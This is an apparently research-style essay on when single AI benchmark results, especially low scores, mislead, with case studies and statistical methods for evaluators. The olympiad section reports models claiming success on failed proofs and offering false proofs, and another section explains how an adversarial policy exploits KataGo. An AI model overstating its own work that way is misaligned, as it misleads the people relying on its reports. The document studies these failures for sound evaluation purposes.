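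Extra reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference in the standard harness, where a little reasoning was worse than none. A little may have been worse because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. But the adapter also raised the score with no reasoning by more than 60 points, when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. So the way the harness handled older moves probably mattered too.

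Results were better with the adapter even though the run at maximum effort cost less, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard harness. The choice of harness can also change which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates the speed of progress. ARC Prize's list shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, without noting that the second score came from a different harness. In the standard harness, scores still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in those two months, so the change of harness accounts for only part of the listed gain.

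### What did people predict from the scores?

Chollet's most successful claim was that pretraining ever larger models on huge amounts of text would not have been enough. He argued this after o3's result in December 2024, because years of such scaling had raised the score on version 1 only from 0% to 5%. According to the launch paper for version 3, models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. This fits the theoretical limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass.

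The test also clearly showed the arrival of reasoning models, with scores jumping from 5% to 75.7% within a year. A saturated benchmark could not have shown this. ARC Prize (2025) credits the test with pinpointing that moment, and the launch paper calls version 1 the only benchmark that precisely identified the change at the time. That may be true of individual tests, but Epoch AI later found an acceleration around then in several broader measures too.

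A wider conclusion from the same low scores turned out to be wrong. Chollet had described language models as stores of memorised programs that could not learn new skills on the fly. By his own account, o3 fixed this by generating and searching through chains of reasoning in ordinary language. The scores from 2020 to 2024 therefore supported a claim about models that answer immediately, and extending it to all language models was wrong. Whether Chollet himself was wrong depends partly on whether o3 counts as the same kind of system, and he thought it did not.

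He also expected version 2 to be difficult, and thought o3 might score below 30% on it even with a great deal of computation. The top score of 24% in the 2025 contest is consistent with that, although the winning program cost only $0.20 per puzzle and was very different from o3. But being right about the difficulty of version 2 was little help in predicting how long it would stay difficult. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on it about a year and a half after his forecast.

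The predictions about version 3 were less accurate. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the creators' view that scores below 1% showed how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. The launch paper said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

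That result undermines the statement's claim about efficient adaptation, at least in small games with fixed rules, but it doesn't directly test innovation. When ARC Prize announced its December results, it pointed to AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Both fit its launch paper's theory that AI does well where it has enough background knowledge and an exact way to check its answers. Even so, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same year is hard to reconcile with "well outside our reach".

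Before the launch, ARC Prize also expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could finish. It has since acknowledged that this prediction failed. The prediction still holds for programs that explore by brute force, but the best language models usually either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as a person. This helps explain how scores could go from almost zero to almost perfect so quickly. It also means that we can tell very little from a score near zero about how close a model is to solving the games.

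The launch paper called version 3, to its authors' knowledge, the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence. If so, anyone who consulted only unsaturated benchmarks of that kind in March 2026 saw only scores below 1%. The reverse mistake, overrating a model based on version 3 alone, became possible in September, when GPT-6 Astra led on that benchmark. Buntz (2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model came only third on Artificial Analysis' broader intelligence index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

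To its credit, ARC Prize has repeatedly warned against reading too much into high scores. Chollet wrote in 2024 that passing version 1 would not amount to general intelligence, and ARC Prize repeated the point about version 3 after GPT-6 Astra's result. It has warned less strongly against reading too much into low scores. Version 4, planned for early 2027, will target what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", using tasks that require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones. Models will probably score badly at first, since ARC Prize is again designing the test around something it thinks they cannot do.

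## When have other single tests misled or warned correctly?

The low scores on ARC-AGI reflected a real limit of models that answer immediately, but not of language models in general. Most of six other well-known tests also led people to both correct and mistaken conclusions.

### A fresh copy of a school arithmetic test

By mid-2024, the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. Many researchers suspected that contamination had inflated these scores, which new problems of the same difficulty could test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 such problems.

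People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number. Other people then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if their answer differed from the writer's. The team also dropped some problems so that the remaining answers were similar in size to GSM8K's, since models do worse with larger numbers.

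Three checks suggested that the new problems matched the old ones well. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained before GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models scored lower on the new problems, by up to about 8 percentage points, including nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models. A score of 70% on 1,205 questions has a standard error of only 1.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the drops, especially when they occur across a whole model family. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

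Memorised questions probably explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was just 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training exposed it to the correct chains of reasoning but not to the questions themselves.

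GSM1k showed that some models' published scores were several points too high. It was also evidence that these models do more than recite answers, because even Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, solved over half of the new problems. These results apply only to school arithmetic and the models of 2024.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a much weaker player could beat KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw.

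A second program, the attacker, trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo. It started from a random network and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not read the network's weights. It first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won more games.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo didn't look ahead. The attacker got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker against the patched version. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won all 1,048 games against patched KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% against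 unpatched KataGo searching ten million positions per move.

The adversarial program that beat KataGo loses to human amateurs, so it did not win through general skill at Go. Human experts learned its strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness.

This is an extreme form of adversarial filtering, and Wang and colleagues knew in advance that KataGo must have some weaknesses. But they also reported that finding one took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack worked in game after game and against other programs, so the result didn't come from a few unlucky moves.

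"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" argues that superhuman average performance does not guarantee good performance in the worst case, and one reliable way to beat the Go program KataGo is enough to prove this. Games won that way would badly mislead anyone using them to measure KataGo's general strength, because they would rank it below an amateur.

### Did AI tools slow programmers down?

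Early in 2025, experienced programmers generally believed that AI tools saved them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measured effect was

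$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}-1.$$

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%.

Becker and colleagues warned against concluding from this slowdown that AI tools don't help programmers. They examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, so the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail to help in the same setting.

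A second study began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is a little over two standard errors if we treat the studies as independent, so the newer tools were probably more helpful.

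METR thinks the second study underestimates the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The cases where AI did best were the most likely to be missing, as happens when solved benchmarks drop out of a discussion.

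The first trial was a sound warning about early-2025 tools in large, mature projects. It also showed that developers can be badly wrong about their own speed. It was probably out of date within a year as evidence about AI coding tools in general, although METR calls its new data only "very weak evidence" of how much the benefit has grown.

### Olympiad proofs four months before a gold medal

Also in early 2025, the best models did about as well as top human contestants in mathematics competitions that ask only for a final number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could also write proofs. They gave the models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts graded each proof out of seven points.

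None of the six models in the first round of grading scored above 5%. Petrov and colleagues concluded that models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and that closing the gap would take substantial advances. They later added five more models, four of which scored between 19% and 30%. The highest score came from a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, whose earlier version had scored 5%. Some of these models came out after the problems were public, so contamination may have helped them.

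In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a Gemini model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). An OpenAI model also earned 35 of 42 points, and a year later a model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

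These were newer models, so their success doesn't show that the models of March 2025 could have done better. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Huang and Yang used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored about 25% on the USAMO, in a harness that made it write a proof, improve it, list the errors and fix them. The harness repeated the last two steps and accepted a proof only if it passed five checks. With the harness, the model solved five of the six IMO problems. Without it, the model had scored 31.6%, even though it could write 32 solutions to each problem and submit the one it judged best.

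One reason for the difference is that the model could use at most 32,768 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning in a single query. It nearly always reached that limit on its first attempt, and each new step reset the limit. MathArena also tried the harness on a university competition held after Huang and Yang had released their code, and the model's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that even the gold medals reflected improved reliability more than new ability. Five of that year's problems were easy or medium by olympiad standards, and the sixth was so hard that no AI system solved it. Its author had written in March, when models were failing the USAMO, that some of them already had much of what its problems required. The low USAMO scores were thus accurate for the setup tested but poor evidence that the models lacked the capacity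 for such proofs.

Another warning in the same paper remained accurate for longer. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. *Beyond Benchmarks* tested something similar in 2026 by altering research statements to make them false and asking models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided offering a false proof 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. GPT-5.4 often offered false proofs even though it had scored 95% on that year's USAMO, which requires written proofs.

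### Puzzles with very long solutions

Three months after the USAMO results, a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), made a broader claim about models that reason at length. It compared them with closely related models that answer without extended reasoning, using four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger step by step, for example by adding disks or blocks. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds scored zero. The paper concluded that reasoning models eventually run into the same "fundamental limitations" as the others.

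*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) soon followed as a reply. Its human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply objects that some solutions were too long for the models' output limits and that some puzzles had no solution. It also argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

Longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, the shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N-1$ moves, although the same simple rule generates every move. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle without a mistake with probability $p^{2^N-1}$.

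| Disks | Moves | Success if 99.9% of moves are right | Success if 99.99% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | 4% |

The score of a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would fall from 77% with eight disks to 2% with twelve, even though the model was just as good at choosing the next move.

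The failures still matter. Someone who needs a long procedure carried out exactly will care about one mistake in a thousand moves, especially if the model doesn't detect it. Output limits and impossible puzzles also can't explain a failure on a puzzle with a short solution. Asking for a short program that prints the moves could help separate the explanations. A correct program would show that the model has the right method and has trouble only with carrying it out step by step. The reply recommends accepting different forms of solution for this reason.

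The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit on reasoning in this class of models, but they do not show that current models can write out 32,767 moves without an error. The paper's findings on small and medium puzzles are better supported than its conclusion about large ones, because it compared closely related models on the same puzzles and output limits matter less at those sizes.

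### A test of common sense that models passed

High scores on the Winograd Schema Challenge misled people in the opposite direction. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as a test that seemed to require common sense (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*). It consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The piano would not fit through the door because it was too wide," "it" means the piano, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", it means the door. Grammar doesn't determine which is meant, so a program would seem to need some knowledge of how objects fit through openings.

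*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that no program did better than chance on the Winograd schema test until 2018, when one scored 57.1% on a set of 285 examples. A year later, a version of the language model RoBERTa with extra training scored 90.1%, about as well as people. The paper concludes that a program could pass by exploiting weaknesses in the test, without having the intelligence the test was meant to show.

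Luck can't explain a score of 90% on 285 questions with two possible answers. But a program could have learned from text that people often call doors narrow and rarely call pianos narrow. Pairing the sentences guards against some shortcuts, since a program that always picked the first noun would get one sentence in each pair wrong, but it doesn't guard against learned associations with the word that changes. If a program could score 85% from such associations alone, a score of 90% would be very weak evidence of common sense.

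The earlier low scores were more informative, because programs that could not do better than guessing on such simple sentences clearly lacked something that people have. Today's models may have much of the common sense that Levesque wanted to measure, but their Winograd scores are not good evidence of it.

### Which features separate the cases?

The warnings from GSM1k, the Go attacks and METR's first trial were mostly correct, at least for the claims their researchers made. The conclusions from the olympiad proofs, the long puzzles and the Winograd sentences were mostly too broad. The table compares all six tests on five features. For the Winograd sentences, the last two columns refer to the low scores before 2018.

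| Test | No filtering against models | Mechanism predicted in advance | Matched control | Survived changes of setup | Persisted in later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1k | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some families |
| Go attacks | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | In retrained versions |
| METR's first trial | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Probably not |
| Olympiad proofs | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
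| Long puzzles | Yes | No | Partly | Disputed | Unclear |
| Winograd sentences | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No |

Filtering questions against models does not distinguish the tests that misled from those that warned correctly, although Humanity's Last Exam and TruthfulQA might suggest that filtering is the main danger. All three tests that misled used questions that nobody had filtered against models, and the Go attackers, which gave one of the soundest warnings, were designed only to make a program fail.

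Whether someone predicted a mechanism in advance doesn't separate the tests that misled from those that warned correctly, either. Levesque had a clear reason to expect that the Winograd sentences would require common sense, but that reason turned out to be wrong. The slowdown METR measured contradicted almost everyone's forecast.

A matched control best distinguishes the tests that warned correctly from those that misled. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on new problems with scores on old ones of the same difficulty, so harder questions could not explain the drop. METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. In the Go experiments, amateurs could beat the attacker, so KataGo did not lose simply because it faced a stronger player. Petrov and colleagues had no matched control. They compared proofs on the USAMO with final answers in easier competitions, so they could not tell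 whether the models struggled with proofs, with harder problems or with the limit on reasoning in one query. The Apple study controlled well for the effect of extended reasoning, but not for the length of the answer.

The next most useful feature is whether a result survives changes to the setup. The drops on GSM1k remained when the team changed the prompts and extracted some answers by hand, and the Go attack kept working when KataGo searched far more positions. But the low score on olympiad proofs rose sharply with a new harness. The slowdown METR measured survived many changes to the analysis, though Becker and colleagues acknowledged that better prompts or harnesses might have removed it. Evaluators can check this before publishing, but they have to wait for later models to see whether a result persists. A warning can also be correct even if the result doesn't persist, as in METR's first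 trial.

The three sound warnings may also look better because their claims were narrower. If Petrov and colleagues had said only that the models of March 2025 rarely produced a full olympiad proof in one query, their paper would belong with the sound warnings. The Apple study would also look better if it had reported only the puzzle sizes at which models failed.

Six cases are also too few to establish which features matter. Suppose each feature were present in three cases picked at random. There are 20 ways to pick three cases from six, so each feature would have a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three sound warnings exactly. With five independent features, the chance of at least one match would be about 23%. Several entries in the table are also judgment calls, made with the outcomes already known.

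These cases are a selected sample, because people remember a low score followed by a gold medal but rarely discuss one that stayed low for years or rose gradually. We therefore can't use the even split between sound and misleading tests to estimate how often single tests mislead. A better study would rate many current benchmarks on these features before anyone knows which low scores will last.

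## How should evaluators argue from many benchmarks that a capacity is missing?

Using matched controls and varying the setup make a single test more trustworthy, but a claim such as "this model cannot plan" covers many tests. An evaluator defending such a claim should decide what it means and which tests count before seeing any scores, then report every result.

### What to settle before looking at scores

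The evaluator first defines the capacity and says what would count as having it. Planning, for example, might mean finding a sequence of at least ten allowed actions that reaches a given goal. A model might count as able to plan if it solves at least half of the planning tasks that a competent person can solve within an hour. The definition needs an absolute standard like this because residuals only compare models with one another, so they can't reveal a weakness that all models share.

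*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. A mathematics benchmark may support a claim about solving test problems without supporting one about reasoning in general (*Measurement to Meaning*, 2025). *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes checking whether a system could pass a test without the capacity being tested, but evaluators who claim that a capacity is missing have more need to check whether a system could have it and still fail.

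Next, the evaluator lists every test that fits the definition, including those models have solved, because a success counts against the claim. Solved tests can also be better understood than new ones. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that some faults in CORE-Bench Hard were found only after scores were high. Scores on a solved test no longer separate strong models, but records of how the models worked might still do so. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes the problem of estimating a new model's capability by comparing its records with those of models whose capability is known.

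The evaluator then records how each test's builders chose the questions. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of benchmarks took their questions only from easily available datasets, and 7.0% relied only on random sampling from a defined range of tasks. Convenient sources can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a benchmark built from them won't show how well models handle larger numbers. The evaluator should also record whether the builders removed questions that models got right, and which models they used, because the model under test may be related to one of them.

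### Which setups to run

Evaluators should run each model in at least two harnesses, since changing the harness alone nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard. Testing a model in only one mediocre setup also tends to produce a negative residual, even if the model has no gap, when the predicted score comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, that index uses the model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort.

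Taking the best score from several setups biases the result upward, because the highest score is partly luck. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the tasks to choose the setup and the other half to score it.

Evaluators should separately test any skill that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, such as following a strict output format or recalling specialised background knowledge. Bean and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend letting the model retry after a formatting mistake.

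Evaluators can also train every model on examples of a benchmark's tasks before testing. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and model rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks. If a planning gap disappears after such training, the model may only have been unfamiliar with the kind of task, or it may have learned to plan from the examples. This check therefore can't show whether the model could plan before the training.

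### Twelve planning tests

Suppose a critic argues that a model is unusually bad at planning and cites two tests with residuals of −1.4 and −1.2. Their average is −1.3, which corresponds to a score of about 61% on a test where the model's general ability predicts 85%. An evaluator lists 12 eligible tests, including those two, and runs the model on all of them. The residuals are −1.4, −1.2, −0.7, −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6.

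Their mean is −0.3 and their standard deviation is 0.6, so the 95% interval for the average gap is

$$-0.3\pm2.20\times\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{12}},$$

or about −0.68 to 0.08. (The 2.20 replaces the usual 1.96 because 12 results give only a rough estimate of the scatter.) Where general ability predicts 85%, the model would be expected to score 81%, with an interval from 74% to 86%. It may be somewhat weak at planning, or it may have no gap at all.

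The two quoted results suggested a large gap mainly because they were the lowest. Even if the model had no planning gap, the lowest two of 12 residuals with this much scatter would average about −0.8.

If the mean and scatter stayed the same, the critic would need about 18 tests for the interval to exclude zero. That would establish only a small weakness, since a model that scores 81% where 85% was expected can plan to some extent. The critic could say "cannot plan" only if the model also failed the absolute standard.

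The calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If the errors on every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would be twice as wide, from −1.06 to 0.46. The evaluator should look for shared graders, harnesses and question sources before trusting the narrower interval. Partial pooling with results from other domains would usually pull the estimate of −0.3 closer to zero.

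### How many missing successes would overturn the result?

Evaluators can't always run every eligible test, and neither critics nor developers publish everything. They can still calculate how many unreported results would change the conclusion. Suppose $k$ published tests show an average shortfall of $d$, the missing ones would show an average shortfall of $m$, and a shortfall of $c$ or less is too small to matter. The number of missing tests that would bring the overall average down to $c$ is

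$$N=\frac{k(d-c)}{c-m}.$$

For the critic's pair, $k=2$ and $d=1.3$. If the missing tests show no shortfall on average and $c=0.5$, then $N=3.2$, so four unreported tests would be enough to overturn the result, and the evaluator found ten.

Researchers who combine published studies call this a fail-safe number. The version above is Orwin's. An older one, by Rosenthal, counts how many missing studies would make the combined result statistically insignificant. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, criticize Rosenthal's version for assuming that the missing studies have an average effect of exactly zero, when some may point the other way, and for ignoring the size of the effect.

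A large fail-safe number can also give false reassurance. *Feeling the future* combined 90 experiments on whether people can sense random events before they happen. It reports a Rosenthal number above 1,000 and an Orwin number of 544, yet few scientists believe in precognition. Missing studies alone probably can't explain this result, but a small bias in the published experiments could. For the same reason, a large fail-safe number for a benchmark failure doesn't rule out a faulty harness.

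A stricter check is to analyse only the results that don't support the claim. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) explains that this corrects for the worst case, in which supporting results are almost infinitely more likely to be published than the rest. Suppose different teams had published the 12 planning results, and only the critic's two were significant failures. The other ten average −0.1, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.19, so the large gap disappears. If supporting results were instead only three times as likely to be published, each of the other ten would count three times, and the weighted average of all 12 would be about −0.18.

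Real effects can pass this check. Among 99 trials that compared blunt-tipped ("atraumatic") needles with conventional ones for spinal taps, 68 did not individually show a significant reduction in headaches. Those 68 trials combined still showed a 29% lower risk of headache, compared with 50% lower across all 99. Mathur reports that in a sample of meta-analyses from many sciences, the worst-case estimate kept the same direction in 66% of cases, and its interval also excluded zero in 25%.

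The check doesn't work when a critic has published only failures, because no other results are left to analyse. It also assumes no further selection among the results that don't support the claim. *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias* (Maier, VanderWeele and Mathur, 2022) recommends statistical models of the publication process, but these can need many results to work well, and 12 may be too few.

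### How to word the claim

The evaluator should state which models, setups and dates the conclusion covers. In the example, the conclusion might read, "In December 2026, tests of model A on 12 planning benchmarks in two harnesses did not show whether it plans worse than its general ability predicts."

If the average had been −0.8 with the same scatter, the interval would have run from −1.18 to −0.42, and the evaluator could have claimed a planning gap for that model in those harnesses. Bringing the mean up to −0.3 would take 20 missing tests with no average shortfall.

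Evaluators who claim that a capacity is missing should say what result would make them withdraw the claim. They might promise to withdraw it if any setup available to ordinary customers brings the average above −0.3 on the same 12 tests. Otherwise, someone committed to the claim can dismiss each later success by saying that the harness was too helpful or the test too easy.

### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording a dated plan before collecting data. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, notes in its handbook that many journals now require preregistration for clinical trials and that it could greatly reduce publication bias.

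Evaluators can game preregistration by testing a released model in private and then registering a "prediction" of what it will do. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering experiments for a model that hasn't been released yet. Researchers develop the experiment on current models, then register the prompts, settings, scoring rules, statistical tests and a rule for which future models qualify. They run the experiment on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

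The study tested this idea by searching for false results across 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. In one task, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, with the second day lower about half the time. Of the configurations that produced a false result with one model, 73.9% on the first task and 72.7% on the second failed to do so with the next. In the preregistered part of the study, six of seven failed to carry over.

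Much of the figure for the second task could be due to chance. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of only 100 pairs of days. Random choices would meet that threshold 31% of the time, so they would fail to repeat the result 69% of the time. The protocol would still be useful in that case, because many of the failures a critic finds by searching are also due to chance.

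An evaluator could register the 12 planning tests for the next model in the same way. If the gap reappeared, it could not be the result of tuning the tests to make the earlier model fail. If the gap disappeared, the claim about the earlier model could still be true, because the new model might be better at planning.

Other recent studies have made their plans hard to change unnoticed. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes criteria locked in a public version history before any data existed, and software that stopped if the provider returned a model version other than the registered one. For *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers registered 13 expected outcomes with numerical limits, along with the text they would publish if an expectation failed, and nine of the 13 expectations held exactly.

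Researchers rarely follow their plans exactly, so they also need to report departures from them. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, reports in a table that only 245 of the 3,600 responses in its main run received the structured scoring planned for all of them. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) followed a stricter rule in its plan and downgraded every claim to "descriptive only" after a recorded deviation.

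Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of published papers shows how a safeguard can fail. Their plan required them to stop if two human coders' agreement about which model a paper had mainly tested scored below 0.80. The score was 0.68, but they checked a different measure, which came out at 0.90, and carried on. We know this because they compared their work with the plan and published the discrepancy.

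### What existing proposals cover

Gringras and Salahshoor also propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist that mainly covers the model and the setup. They want journals to reject papers that omit any of three items: the exact model version, whether the claim concerns the best available models or a particular tier, and whether reasoning was switched on. Reporting these would usually take two sentences, yet only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed the reasoning setting. But no item covers why the researchers chose a benchmark or which others they ran. The critic in the example could complete the whole checklist and still quote only the two planning tests with the worst results.

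Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations are mostly for people who build benchmarks. They include defining the capacity, sampling tasks properly, checking for contamination and using statistics to compare models. Only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used statistics this way. Their advice to analyse errors is especially relevant here, because a low score on a planning test is poor evidence about planning if most failures come from misread instructions. The review covers only conference papers, so it misses many benchmarks that AI companies release themselves.

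Akhtar and colleagues, who focus on how benchmarks age, recommend using enough questions to separate good models, refreshing the questions, reporting uncertainty and the spread among top scores, and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a test. Retiring a solved test from a leaderboard makes sense, but its results should stay on the evaluator's list. In slides about the study, Akhtar and colleagues also warn that governments often can't update fixed lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks go stale.

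*Measuring the Ruler* (Schmon, 2026) argues that evaluators must validate a benchmark for each system, because the same score can support different conclusions about models with different training. For example, a high score on the ARC-AGI puzzles may mean one thing for a model that has practised millions of similar puzzles and another for a model that has seen none. A short Validity Transfer Report would make benchmark papers state the assumptions behind the conclusions drawn from scores.

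Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* similarly distinguishes rankings, which only have to be consistent, from claims about capability, which have to hold beyond the benchmark. Rankings barely changed across 264,761 reworded questions, but the score fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators need to validate the low score as much as the high one, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 later turned out to depend heavily on the harness.

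### Who decides which tests are eligible?

The evaluator's list of tests is itself a selection, and small changes to it can change the conclusion. If the evaluator left out the planning test with the residual of 0.6, the interval would run from −0.75 to −0.01, which excludes zero. Someone who dropped that test after seeing the results could therefore report a statistically significant gap, even though the full list leaves the question unsettled.

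The evaluator therefore has to set the eligibility rule first, and it should be precise enough that someone else applying it would get the same list of tests. People who disagree about the claim could also each name tests before anyone runs them. The evaluator can then report results for the combined list and for each side's list.

If the lists give very different answers, people may be using "planning" to mean different capacities. Tools such as *BenchBrowser* (2026), which finds benchmark questions that match a stated capability, can help show whether the disagreement comes from the scoring, the framing of the questions or the range of skills covered. No list is neutral, but publishing one lets readers dispute what it includes and see which tests a critic left out.

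### Can evaluators keep up with new models?

Evaluators can keep up with new models appearing every month because the slowest parts of this work, such as defining the capacity, listing the tests and recording how builders chose the questions, don't depend on the model and need only occasional updates. Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on March 25, 2026, and by June they had run it on six models released after that date.

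Cost may be a bigger obstacle than time. GPT-6 Astra's maximum-effort runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $43,000 across the two harnesses, so 12 equally expensive tests would cost over $500,000. Evaluators can save money by running a random sample of each test's tasks rather than dropping tests, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tests. If each planning test had 200 tasks and typical scores were near 85%, running only 50 tasks from each would widen the interval by about 15%, while dropping half of the tests would widen it by more than 60%.

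When even that is too slow or expensive, the evaluator can still make a narrower claim by reporting a dated result about one model, without presenting it as a finding about AI in general. That claim remains true after the next model comes out.

### How much evidence does a safety decision need?

The standard of proof for concluding that a model lacks a capacity should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A company that wrongly decides a model can't plan its delivery routes loses some money, but if a government wrongly decides that a model can't help build a weapon, people may die.

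Let $C_1$ be the cost of treating a capable model as incapable, and $C_0$ the cost of treating an incapable model as capable. Acting as if the capacity is missing has the lower expected cost only if the probability that the model has it is below

$$\frac{C_0}{C_0+C_1}.$$

If missing a dangerous capacity and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing the capacity is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

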